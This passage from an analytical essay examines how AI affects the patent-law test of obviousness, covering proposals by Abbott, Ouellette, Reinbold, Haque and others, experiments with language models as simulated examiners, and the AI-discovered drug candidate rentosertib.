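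This conclusion depends on the best machines becoming common. If the most capable models stay inside the companies that train them, the standard machine will always lag behind, and those companies can keep patenting what it misses. Abbott doesn't discuss that case at length, but his remark that the second stage rewards early adopters of inventive machines suggests a similar advantage.

Abbott is not troubled by a world with hardly any patents. If the average worker can invent, inventions will appear without a reward. Owners of machines might keep their results secret, but they would run a considerable risk that somebody else's machine would find the same thing. He makes an exception for products such as medicines, where the expensive part comes after the invention, and would consider other rewards there, such as a period of market exclusivity.

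Abbott writes that the stricter test of obviousness might lead to a "technological arms race" to build computers that outdo the standard, which he calls desirable as an incentive to innovate. He makes this prediction in a single sentence, without evidence, and does not weigh the benefit against any harm to safety. He also expects inventive machines to concentrate wealth and patents in large companies such as Google and IBM. He sees this as another reason for a stricter test, because fewer inventions that would be made anyway would then be patented.

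Abbott presented the proposal to Congress in June 2023, in written testimony for a Senate subcommittee on intellectual property (Abbott, 2023). He repeated the machine standard, the reproduction test and the prediction that patents would eventually end, and he now placed that end in a "likely distant" future. He gave the modelling of protein folding as an example of work that once required inventive skill and may become routine with AI.

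In the same testimony, Abbott asked Congress to allow patents on inventions that an AI conceived without a human inventor. He had been lead counsel in Thaler v. Vidal, where the Federal Circuit refused to allow such a patent. His two requests are consistent if a patent should depend on the result and never on how somebody reached it, even though one would allow patents on more inventions and the other on fewer. Both would also make it more valuable to own a machine more advanced than everyone else's.

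### Has AI use become standard?

Judging obviousness by a person who uses AI is justified if AI commonly helps the average researcher, but judging it by the machine itself requires showing that machines are the usual way of inventing in the field. Recent studies provide fairly good evidence on the first point and poor evidence on the second.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that only about 7 percent used it rarely or never, but notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found much lower use, though most researchers had at least tried AI: 25.9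 percent used it daily and 22.2 percent never did. That survey had 6,215 complete responses from researchers at two organisations and was broadly representative of both, according to its summary, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*. The difference may reflect the later date of the 2026 survey as well as how its participants were recruited.

What they use it for matters more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis was the main use, at 33.7 percent of sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important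 to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Using AI for these tasks makes a worker faster and better informed, but it does not yet mean that her machine invents.

Some scientists use AI in ways that come closer to inventing. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ChatGPT study, 68 percent of the scientists in the study had used the tools to explore or refine research ideas. In 36 percent of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked for help with an existing idea, in 35 percent the scientist supplied the question, and in 23 percent ChatGPT was asked to propose what to study. A research question is not an invention, but asking a model which additives to combine is a similar request. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants,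 and that they use these models to predict, simulate and generate candidates, and general chatbots to help with analysis, code and manuscripts. Researchers thus already use both kinds of AI, which Abbott's stages don't quite anticipate. He expected specialised AI to become the standard in some fields first and general AI to arrive much later.

AI's role in discovery varies widely by field. AI models have solved open problems in mathematics, where machines are most visibly making discoveries, but theorems are not patentable, so obviousness hardly matters there. Biologists and chemists have seen less change, which Hall attributes partly to the difficulty of checking results. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Protein structure prediction is probably the best candidate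 for a problem on which AI has become the standard method, though knowing a protein's shape is usually only a step towards an invention.

In the survey of 637 scientists, 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This suggests that AI already supplies more ideas than laboratories can test, which would help a challenger argue that a given idea was obvious to try. But the challenger must also show a reasonable expectation of success, and the survey offers less support for that. Among those who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. People don't normally check a tool that closely if they consider it as reliable as Kubin required cloning techniques to be.

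A court could therefore reasonably assume that many researchers in 2026 have a general AI model for reading, programming and data analysis. None of these studies identifies a field in which machines do most of the inventing, but none was designed to count inventions. Two of the samples consist of people who already use a particular company's product, and the ChatGPT study covers academics, whereas many patents come from industry. A 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student reported that AI raised materials discoveries and patent filings at a large company, but MIT disowned it in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data. A survey from 2026 is also of little use in a dispute over an application from 2020.

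Abbott foresaw the lack of data and proposed a duty of disclosure five years before Truong did. His duty would apply whenever a machine did what would make a person an inventor. The Patent Office could then count the disclosures in each subclass and see whether people or machines were responsible for most inventions. Since Thaler v. Vidal, however, an applicant who discloses that a machine conceived the whole invention loses the patent, because the invention has no lawful inventor. Few applicants would disclose this, so the count of machine inventions would be too low. Applicants have tended to leave AI out even without such a penalty. Ni cites a study by Rai that found only a fairly small number of patents held by AI-native drug companies mentioned the use of AI. Abbott's disclosure duty would probably work only with the change in inventorship law that he also proposed.

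### Whether skill decides cases, and who finds the problem

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, agrees with Abbott that the test of obviousness should adjust as computers make inventing cheaper. But in *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), her comments on a draft of his article, she doubts that redefining the skilled person would achieve much. Few cases seem to depend on how skilled that person is. The law has never defined what makes a difference obvious to someone, so a judge can assume a more capable person and still reach the same conclusion. Abbott himself notes that courts rarely make explicit findings about skill.

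But litigants have mostly argued about education and experience, as Mobil and Amoco did. A doctorate instead of a master's degree seldom changes what a chemist would think of trying, whereas a model that reduces 79,800 pairs of additives to ten does. Kubin, where better tools changed the outcome, is also evidence against Ouellette's doubt about the effect of AI. But it supports her view that the existing test is flexible enough, in which case Abbott's new standard may be unnecessary.

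Her objection to the reproduction test is harder to answer. The result depends on the problem someone gives the machine, and for many inventions the difficult part is finding the problem. Suppose the pump seals crack because traces of copper from the fittings make the rubber age faster, and nobody in the trade suspects it. Other manufacturers ask their models for additives that withstand heat, and get poor results. One engineer discovers the copper, asks for an additive that counteracts it, and has the answer within a minute. An examiner who asks the standard machine to protect rubber from copper will find the seal obvious, but one who asks for a seal that lasts longer may get nothing useful. The wording of the request thus brings back the hindsight that the test was supposed to remove.

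Courts could reduce the difficulty by allowing only requests based on problems that people in the field knew about before the filing date. KSR gives this rule some support, because courts applying it look to the field's known needs for a reason to combine known parts. Under such a rule, the examiner could not mention copper, and the engineer would keep her patent unless the machine found the cause unprompted. Abbott accepts that formulating the problem can take enough skill to make someone an inventor, but he expects this to change once general AI can identify problems itself. The requests for research questions in the ChatGPT study suggest that scientists have begun to share this work with AI, but the study does not show how often the answers led to anything.

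Ouellette would rather have courts ask openly whether an invention would have come about without the prospect of a patent. Assuming a more capable skilled person does not resolve that question. She observes that many promising drug candidates are already obvious, in the sense that a chemist would think of them, yet no company will pay for trials without some way to recover the money.

### Private data and the standard machine

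Ni argues that any test that gives the skilled person AI faces the difficulty of identifying an average model. This difficulty is even more serious for Abbott, because his test needs an actual machine or a close description of one. In drug discovery there may not be a single machine to choose, since designing a new molecule can involve one model that generates candidates and another that optimises them, and a company may have tuned both on its own data.

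Ni adds that this data is not prior art because it is confidential, so neither the skilled person nor a standard machine limited to public information could know what it contains. Researchers in the industry complain that the consistent public data sets for a given task are usually smaller than those inside large drug companies. A molecule that a company's model finds easily with private data may therefore look surprising to an examiner and get a patent. Ni concludes that AI could make the test too lenient, the opposite of what Abbott predicts, as well as too strict.

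Abbott thought private data would be the most likely way around his standard. He defends the existing rule, arguing that it encourages companies to produce and analyse new data. His prediction that everything will become obvious depends on the advantage of private data fading as machines learn to do more with less data, and neither he nor Ni offers evidence about how quickly this is happening. If the advantage doesn't fade, the machine standard would mainly hurt inventors who rely on public data and purchased models. Companies with large private datasets could still get patents, and so presumably could a frontier developer that trains its best models on data it never releases.

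### A team, or an ordinary user of AI

Other scholars would keep humans in the test but change which humans the examiner imagines. In *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, which Ni discusses, Traficonte and Armstrong (2024) argue that research across several fields has made the single skilled person unrealistic, and they propose a team instead. American courts have already taken some steps in this direction. In *Immunex v. Sanofi* (2018), a federal court in California accepted that the skilled person in a drug case might have worked as part of a multidisciplinary team. But a party has to justify combining different kinds of expertise. In 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board rejected a definition of the skilled person as someone with both an engineering and a medical degree because the challenger had given no explanation or evidence for it.

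A team can include a machine-learning specialist, which makes it easier to assume that someone knows how to tune a model and prepare its data. A court would still have to decide which model the team has and, because each member must have only ordinary skill, how much tuning an ordinary specialist would do.

Reinbold, in *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), imagines a person of ordinary skill in AI. Examiners would look at what the user contributed: where she started, which data and type of machine learning she chose, how far she controlled the process, and whether she had reason to expect success. Under this approach, the seal maker who only types in a request and tests the ten suggestions has done what any ordinary user would do, so her seal is probably obvious. If she had combined several neglected data sets and chosen an unusual method to analyse them, the same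 seal might deserve a patent.

Reinbold offers this proposal partly as an answer to Abbott, who predicts that everything will become obvious. Reinbold thinks this prediction rests on an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. He argues that an invention does not become obvious just because AI produced it, and that the AI of 2020 was a tool that depended on its user's choices. But the proposal is legally weak because it compares the inventor's effort with the AI's. An examiner who refuses a patent on the seal because its inventor only typed a request comes close to doing what the last sentence of section 103 forbids.

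Reinbold's standard also depends on users still having important choices to make. Models can increasingly select data and methods themselves, and he would not allow patents on inventions an AI makes independently. If users keep making fewer of these choices, his standard will rule out more and more patents and end up close to the result he set out to avoid.

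## Testing an invention against a language model from before the filing date

Abbott's reproduction test needs a machine that existed when the applicant filed. Examiners usually review an application much later, when the developer may have replaced that machine several times. *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI* (Haque, Rose and DeSetto, 2024) therefore proposes that the patent office keep old models. An examiner would give the inventor's problem to a model from before the filing date and treat its answer as evidence of what an ordinary worker with AI would have obtained.

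The "razor" in their title is a principle for cutting out needless work. If examiners ask what commonly available AI could have produced, they no longer have to find out how much of an invention came from a person rather than a machine. They also depend less on applicants to admit using AI. Like Schellekens, Haque and colleagues expect the bar to rise as the tools spread, without a new rule.

Someone has to preserve the old models, though. Haque and colleagues put the gap between filing and examination at two to three years, and developers often don't maintain old versions. A model can also change while keeping its name. Their paper cites a test in which GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers in March 2023 and 2.4 percent in June. The USPTO could build its own models, indexed by month or even by day, to approximate those in industry. It could also store the industry's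 models, or ask Congress to require developers to store them.

Open-weight models are easier to preserve because anyone can download the files and run them years later. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, uses Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as its example. But if inventors mostly used stronger closed models that nobody had archived, a test on open models would set the standard for a patent too low.

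### From the problem to the claim

Haque and colleagues have the examiner play a curious worker and use "simple prompting", but leave most of the procedure open. Gierse and colleagues, four German patent attorneys, fit the query into the European Patent Office's usual method, which derives a technical problem from the difference between the invention and the closest earlier document. Together, the two articles suggest a four-step test, shown here with the pump seal that contains additives A and B.

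1. **Choose the model.** The examiner picks one that workers in the field were using before the filing date. Its training data will end some months earlier, so she may have to supply what others published in between, because the skilled person is presumed to know it.
2. **State the problem.** She describes it as the trade saw it: seals in hot-water pumps crack after about 1,000 hours, and manufacturers want them to last longer. She mentions neither additive.
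3. **Sample the answers.** A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. She fixes the settings, asks a set number of times and keeps every answer.
4. **Compare them with the claim.** She checks whether an answer falls within the claim, whether it contains enough detail for a worker to make the seal, and whether that worker would have had reason to expect success.

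The second step is hard to do without hindsight. European law forbids a problem statement that points to the solution, but the examiner already knows the invention when she chooses the closest earlier document. If she starts from a published seal that contains A, the model only has to pick A's partner from the 399 other additives, instead of picking the right pair from 79,800. Gierse and colleagues describe a "temporal paradox" in which the model has to answer a question that nobody could have asked at the time, because an examiner can only formulate it once she knows the invention.

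The answer's status as evidence is also unclear. It isn't prior art, because nobody published it before the filing date (unlike machine-written disclosures that somebody does publish). Gierse and colleagues compare it to an expert's opinion. They cite T 1193/23 and T 206/22, in which the European office's Boards of Appeal held that the output of models such as ChatGPT does not reflect the skilled person's understanding. The boards objected that the output depends on context, that the training data are unknown, and that nothing ties the answer to the relevant date. An archived model removes only the objection about the date. In autumn 2025, the prevailing view was still that the European skilled person does not routinely use generative AI, but the four attorneys expect litigants to start submitting answers from old models.

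### How many attempts?

Suppose the archived model proposes A with B in 2 percent of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* answers contains the pair is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table also includes a stronger model that proposes the pair in 10 percent of its answers.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one hit, 2 percent model | Chance of at least one hit, 10 percent model |
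|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

The examiner will probably grant the patent on the seal if she may ask the weaker model ten times and probably refuse it if she may ask a hundred times, even though the invention and the prior art are the same. The choice of model matters about as much as the number of attempts, so Abbott's difficulty of picking a representative machine also applies here.

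Gierse and colleagues ask whether a single hit should be enough or whether the model must find the solution with some minimum probability, but they don't propose a figure. Requiring a minimum share of hits seems better, because extra attempts would then make the estimate more precise without making a finding of obviousness more likely. If the rule required 10 hits in 100 attempts, the 2 percent model would meet it less than once in ten thousand tests. Parties would also have to disclose every attempt, because otherwise a challenger could run thousands and show the court only the one that worked. Failures also need careful interpretation, since a model that finds the solution 3 percent of the time would still fail all 100 attempts in about one test out of twenty.

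The law sets no minimum share, but the office could base one on how much work it takes to check answers. A worker with a hundred suggestions still has to find the good one. Testing a hundred different pairs would fill the seal maker's twenty-sample oven five times and take ten weeks, while a programmer can often test a hundred versions of an algorithm in an afternoon. The office could run the model several hundred times to estimate how often it suggests the solution, then calculate the chance that a worker testing the usual number of candidates for that field would have found it. For twenty pairs and the 2 percent model, that chance is one in three. This approach would fit KSR's requirement of a finite number of predictable options, though a court would still have to decide whether one in three is enough.

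*PatRe* (2026), a benchmark in which models write examiners' refusals and applicants' replies, sets the models' "temperature", the control for randomness, to zero so that results are consistent. With that setting, the examiner would get nearly the same answer each time, but she could not tell whether the model had the pair as a close second choice or would never have proposed it.

### Probability as a measure of obviousness

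An examiner could also try to read the probability directly from the model. In *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models*, Lee (2022) trained models called PatentGPT-J on American patents from 1976 to 2020 and measured how many keystrokes they would save a person writing patent claims by suggesting the next word or part of a word. On 500 claims from patents granted in early 2022, the best model saved 56.8 percent of keystrokes. Lee asked whether text with a high probability might count as obvious and text with a low probability as non-obvious, but left the question to legal scholars.

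The keystroke figures don't support that reading. All the claims came from granted patents, which the Office had considered non-obvious, yet the models still predicted more than half of the keystrokes. Much of a claim is standard phrasing. The model is also given the start of the claim, so it already has part of the invention. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, did slightly worse than one about a thirteenth of its size, which suggests that the score has little to do with technical ability. A better measure would be the probability of the solution given only the problem, added up over every way of wording the solution, which repeated sampling can roughly estimate.

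### Asking for a verdict instead of a solution

In *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem*, Oppenheimer proposes giving a model the rules and the prior art and asking it whether the invention was obvious. His main concern is that applicants cannot predict the outcome. Obviousness accounted for 39 percent of the USPTO's claim rejections in the year to February 2024. In September 2024, applicants were waiting 26.3 months on average for a final outcome, long after their applications had normally been published and were no longer secret. If they could try the Office's model before filing, they would know more about what they would get in exchange for disclosing the invention. Oppenheimer expects this to encourage patenting, though inventors who got an unfavourable answer would presumably keep the invention secret where they could.

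Oppenheimer also hopes to reduce hindsight bias, which can have a large effect. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) summarises a 2007 experiment by Mandel in which 42 percent of mock jurors called an invention obvious in foresight, against 71 percent in hindsight. Oppenheimer suggests withholding the application from the model, or at least instructing the model to disregard it. But a model cannot judge a claim it has not received, and the prompt he sketches includes the claimed invention. Withholding the solution works only if the examiner asks the model to produce one, as Haque and colleagues propose.

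Oppenheimer tried the idea once, on the plough dispute in Graham v. John Deere. He gave a commercial model called ITUS the text of the patent application, the prior art as the courts had described it, and a list of legal rules. The model "leaned to" obviousness, which was also the Supreme Court's conclusion. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the courts had already selected the relevant documents and this famous case may well have been in the model's training data.

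In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026), a law professor with fifteen patents, calls a machine in the skilled person's role a CHOSITA, a "computer having ordinary skill in the art". He thinks one can now simply ask it whether an invention is obvious. In June 2025 he asked several chatbots this about a patent on a liquid-crystal display. ChatGPT repeated the legal requirements without applying them, Grok gave no response, and Claude answered that the patent would probably survive. Perritt then told Claude to look for prior art beyond the documents cited in the patent, and it answered that the invention was probably obvious. A wider search is a good reason to change a verdict, but if one follow-up request can reverse the result, the rules would have to specify how many such requests an examiner may make.

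Larger experiments also give reasons for caution. In *PANORAMA*, Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) collected 8,143 American examination records and tested twelve models on three parts of an examiner's work. In the last part, a model received a claim and the relevant passages of earlier patents, and had to allow the claim, reject it as not new or reject it as obvious. Random guessing would score 32.33. GPT-4o scored 34.69 at best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 45.40 when it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o did much better at picking out the relevant earlier patents, scoring 56.95 against 5.63 for guessing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Models may nonetheless remain better at finding documents than at judging them. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B predicted novelty decisions more accurately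 than people did, but judging novelty only requires comparing a claim with one earlier document.

Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, examined how much a simulated examiner's verdict depends on its instructions. They made fourteen simulated examiners from a single model, Qwen3-235B, by changing five settings, including strictness and how much evidence an examiner needs before combining documents. Each decided the same 100 appeal cases. The most lenient examiner allowed the claims or an amendment in 99.5 percent of its decisions, and the strictest in 7 percent. Raising strictness alone cut the rate from 41.6 to 8 percent. The examiners disagreed mostly at the obviousness stage. At least one simulated examiner matched the direction of the real outcome in 99 of the 100 cases, which is to be expected when one almost always favoured the applicant and another almost always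 refused.

A model's verdicts can change even when its instructions don't. *PriorProof* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to judge whether formal mathematical proofs contained new techniques, and an identical second run changed 17 of 100 decisions. Patent offices are inconsistent too. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a study by Lemley and Sampat, which found that the USPTO had granted patents on 60 percent of the applications that the European office rejected. A fairly unreliable model could therefore still be an improvement, but these experiments don't show whether it would be.

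In all of these studies, the model was given the invention first. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an older model could solve the problems behind later patents without seeing the claims. Such a study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take applications filed after a model's release, ask the model to solve each problem a few hundred times, and check whether it finds the refused inventions more often than the granted ones. Until someone makes that comparison, the dated-model test is a reasonable idea but an unvalidated one.

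### Perritt's flash of insight

If models keep improving, everything could eventually become obvious under the dated-model test, as it does under Abbott's. Perritt therefore looks for a kind of invention that computers cannot produce. He contrasts Thomas Edison, whose staff tried one possibility after another, with Nikola Tesla, who said he conceived an alternating-current motor in a sudden vision while walking in Budapest. Perritt thinks AI can do Edison's kind of work but cannot have Tesla's flashes of insight, because a language model learns from what people have written, and nobody has yet written about a new insight. He advises patent lawyers to ask clients which parts of an invention came to them in a flash, and to draft the claims around those parts.

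The argument has a gap, because a model may be able to produce an idea that is missing from its training data. Nobody had written about A with B either, but a model trained on the published ageing data could still rank the pair near the top. AI models have also solved open problems in mathematics, which required proofs that no one had published.

The law also poses a problem for Perritt's argument. In 1941, the Supreme Court required a "flash of creative genius" for a patent, and in Graham it read the last sentence of section 103 as abandoning that test. Perritt accepts this, and agrees that an inventor cannot win by testifying that the idea came while jogging. He expects flashes to matter because an examiner won't be able to trace a path from the prior art to the invention. But an invention with no such path is non-obvious however the inventor found it, and if a later model can find the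 path, the flash won't protect the patent. His distinction may help lawyers choose what to claim, but it doesn't set a limit on what machines will make obvious.

### Knowledge from after the filing date

An examiner who has no old model might use a current one and tell it to ignore everything after the filing date. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to use only records published before a cutoff. Such an instruction can restrict the documents the model retrieves, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. Oppenheimer assumes that a machine can disregard forbidden information more easily than a person can.

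Perritt's trials suggest otherwise. Claude's second answer about the display gave November 2002 as the relevant date and then relied on documents from 2005. In another trial, Claude called a patent obvious because of a document filed three days after it. Perritt also asked whether William Shockley's 1948 work on the field-effect transistor would have been obvious, and told Claude to leave out the opinions of the lawyers at Bell Labs, where Shockley worked. Claude still treated Bell Labs' decision not to seek a patent as a sign of obviousness, and drew on a historical study from 1998. These are one user's trials with a 2025 model, but they show the kind of hindsight that Oppenheimer wants to remove.

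An archived model avoids most of this if the examiner turns off web search. One problem remains under American law, which generally disregards what inventors themselves disclosed in the year before filing. If the seal maker posted a paper about A and B eight months before her application, and a developer trained a model on it soon afterwards, the model could defeat her patent by repeating her own work. The examiner would need a model trained before the paper appeared, which might be much weaker than the one the trade was using when she filed.

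### Questions that contain the answer

Like Ouellette, Haque and colleagues recognise that the creative step may lie in the question. They add that a good prompt looks simple once written. They suggest that examiners consider whether the inventor used unusual phrasing or jargon, whether other prompts lead to the same result, and whether similar ones fail.

Perritt's account of one of his own projects shows how easily a prompt can give the solution away. He was designing a drone to protect farm animals from predators, and he counts two of its features as possible flashes of insight: it looks for any animal that does not belong to the flock, and it detects that animal by its heat. One of his early prompts to four chatbots already asked whether a drone could find a predator by identifying something "not of the flock or herd", perhaps with infrared sensors. An examiner who reused this prompt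 would probably get both features back and conclude that they were obvious. One who only asked how to keep foxes away from hens might get a fence. (The chatbots did suggest nets and fences to Perritt.)

Wording can affect the result more than chance does. Suppose an examiner considers ten reasonable ways to describe the seal problem. Nine never lead the model to A with B, and the tenth does so in 20 percent of attempts. The average is again 2 percent, but an examiner who makes ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting the pair at least once with the tenth wording and no chance with any other. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), a study based on the European patent attorneys' examination, found that modest changes in wording affect what models produce. The office could have someone who has not seen the claim write several versions of the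 problem, and then average the results. That person would still need a briefing from somebody who knows what the invention is for.

### What the oven adds

A text model can suggest combining A with B, but only an ageing test shows that the seal lasts 5,000 hours. Haque and colleagues accept that a model may write a complete, working algorithm, but that its suggestions in chemistry, biotechnology or even mechanics need extensive testing. A match between the model's answer and the patent claim is therefore weaker evidence of obviousness for a seal than for software.

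The lack of a laboratory can also make an obvious invention look non-obvious. A real worker tests the model's first suggestions, tells it what happened and asks again. Suppose the first ten pairs all fail, but the three that contain A last slightly longer than the others. Given those results, the model might put A with B at the top of its second list. The examiner doesn't have those results, because nobody ran the tests before the filing date, so her archived model may never suggest that pair. The seal would then look non-obvious even though two rounds of routine work would have produced it.

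Haque and colleagues go too far when they write that an invention is non-obvious "by definition" if an examiner cannot easily replicate it with the AI of the time. A model may fail because it has no laboratory, and it may miss something that people would find obvious, such as where to put the sensor on a car pedal. The result is more informative when the model does find the solution, at least if the question was fair and testing the suggestion was cheap.

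## AI-designed drugs, where finding the molecule is cheap and proving it is not

A manufacturer can test a pump seal in two weeks, but a company with a promising medicine faces years of tests in animals and people. According to Ni, the trade association PhRMA estimates that a new medicine takes an average of ten to fifteen years and $2.6 billion to develop, and only 12 percent of the candidates that enter clinical trials win American approval. So far, AI seems to have cut the cost of finding molecules much more than the cost of proving that they work. If a court cancels a patent because AI made the molecule easy to find, it may also remove the company's reason to pay for the trials.

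### Rentosertib, from target to trials

Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how Insilico Medicine, where many of them work, found the drug with AI.

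The team first needed a target, a molecule in the body for the drug to act on. They entered data from patients' tissue, scientific publications, grant applications and trial records into Insilico's program PandaOmics. They limited the search to kinases, a class of enzymes that pass signals within cells, and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Other researchers had linked it to processes that drive scarring but had not studied it as a target for this disease.

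A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. The team started from published crystal structures of the enzyme and specified which pocket the molecule should fill and where it should form a bond. Chemists made and tested some of these molecules. The first compounds bound TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further optimisation produced rentosertib.

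It is not entirely clear when Insilico first applied for a patent on it. Rai (2025), in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, names an American patent first filed in 2019. Ren and colleagues cite an international application published in 2022, which suggests a first filing in 2020 or 2021. The date matters because a court would assume that the skilled person had only the tools people in the field had before the filing.

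| Step | Date or duration | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target, designing the molecule and choosing the candidate | About 18 months | Yes, the usual time is three to five years |
| First patent filing | 2019, according to Rai | Does not apply |
| Phase I, safety in 78 healthy volunteers | Results published in March 2024 | No saving reported |
| Phase IIa, 71 patients in China for 12 weeks | Positive result in 2024 | No saving reported |
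| Phase III | Started in July 2026, first patient dosed in September | No saving reported |

AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years on the first step, judging by the usual time estimated in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another review, puts the cost up to the choice of candidate at about $150,000, but warns that the figure comes from the industry. The $150,000 presumably leaves out the cost of building the software. Even so, the lowest estimate that Ni cites for developing a new drug, $314 million, is about two thousand times as high.

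In phase IIa, doctors randomly assigned patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The main sign of benefit was an improvement in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. A difference of almost 120 millilitres would matter to patients, but each group had only about eighteen people. The phase III trial, which the company announced in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), will test whether the effect is real. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose on September 9. If Rai's date is right, about seven of the patent's twenty years had passed by then.

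### Could a stricter test have defeated the patent?

Someone challenging a patent on rentosertib as obvious could cite a fair amount of evidence. The structure of its target enzyme, TNIK, was public, other researchers had already published two molecules that block it, and chemists commonly design drugs for the pocket that Insilico chose. PandaOmics is also commercially available. If researchers in the field were using it before the filing date, a court could ask whether they would also have ranked TNIK as the top target.

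Insilico could answer that the ranking depended on the filters its team chose, and that the first molecules were unsuitable as drugs. An examiner with an archived model would not have the laboratory results that guided the later rounds. But Ren and colleagues describe a "time machine" check of their method, in which they trained models on data from before a certain date and tested whether these could predict which targets the industry would take up later. This resembles the dated-model test, although it predicts what companies will study, not what they will patent. A challenger could use a similar check to argue that a target was predictable.

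The poor odds in clinical trials would not help Insilico much. Rai points out that the success a skilled person must reasonably expect is only being able to make the molecule and having at least one use for it, not curing patients. A drug candidate with a 12 percent chance of approval can therefore be obvious.

Ni suggests two arguments that could save such patents for now. One is that the drug acts on a new target. In *In re Sponnoble* (1969), an American appeals court accepted that finding the source of a problem can be inventive even if the remedy is obvious once the source is known. The other is that the drug has an unexpected property of a different kind, as when a painkiller turns out not to be addictive. Courts give such a property more weight than unexpected strength.

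The first argument suits rentosertib, but it is weakened by the fact that AI found the target as well as the molecule. Ni thinks a challenger would need substantial evidence that ordinary researchers could do both with public tools. That evidence will become easier to get as the tools improve, and Ni expects these arguments to work only for a time. The Federal Circuit also held in *Janssen v. Teva* (2024) that a skilled person's reason for making an invention need not be the problem its inventor had in mind. A researcher who wanted to block TNIK for some other disease might have arrived at the same molecule.

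Commercial success, one of the traditional secondary considerations, usually comes too late to help an applicant show that a drug was not obvious. A company cannot sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which normally happens years after the patent office has decided.

### Why nobody may test an obvious molecule

Suppose trials cost $100 million per candidate and 12 percent of candidates succeed. A company then spends about $830 million on trials for each drug that reaches the market. A generic manufacturer can wait to see which drug succeeds, analyse the pill and show that its copy behaves the same way in the body. Because it pays for none of the failures, it can charge much less. Secrecy offers no protection, because chemists can easily work out a small molecule's structure from the finished product. Without a patent or some other protection, the first company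 would probably not start the trials.

Benjamin Roin argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009) that drug companies screen promising molecules for patentability and drop those for which they cannot get a strong patent. His evidence, as Rai describes it, includes interviews. This fits Ouellette's point that a drug candidate can be obvious and still go untested.

Roin's evidence is qualitative, and drug companies have an interest in stressing how much they need patents. But a statistical study he published with Eric Budish and Heidi Williams in 2015 supports the same conclusion. A patent's term runs from filing, so longer trials use up more of it. The study found that companies favour drugs for late-stage cancer, which need shorter trials, over drugs for prevention or early-stage disease. The study concerns the length of protection, not obviousness, but it suggests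 that patent rules influence which medicines companies test.

The loss to patients is harder to estimate. A company that drops one molecule for lack of a patent may test another that is nearly as good and easier to protect. In that case, patients lose only the difference between the two. AI could increase the loss if it made the alternatives obvious too, because the company would then have no well-protected molecule to test. The earlier evidence comes from a time when companies could usually find a well-protected alternative.

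### Data the skilled person doesn't have

Ni warns that private data creates the opposite danger, because it can make a company's routine results look surprising to a court that considers only public information.

Rai describes an experiment at the drug company AbbVie that suggests how much such data can add. The company's scientists trained a model on laboratory safety data for more than a million compounds and used it to predict off-target effects, meaning effects on parts of the body's chemistry that a drug is not supposed to affect. For 857 molecules that had failed in trials or won approval, the model predicted over 70 percent of the known effects. A small company without the data could not build this model.

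Suppose a company uses such a model to choose among a hundred similar molecules, and the one the model ranks first turns out to be unusually safe for the heart. The company expected this, and the work was routine, but the safety would probably still count in law as an unexpected result and support a patent.

Knowing which model a company used would not fully solve the problem. Ni cites studies in which small adjustments to a model's settings, or extra training on a small data set, changed its performance considerably. A court would have little way of knowing whether the skilled person's version of the model would have performed better or worse than the inventor's.

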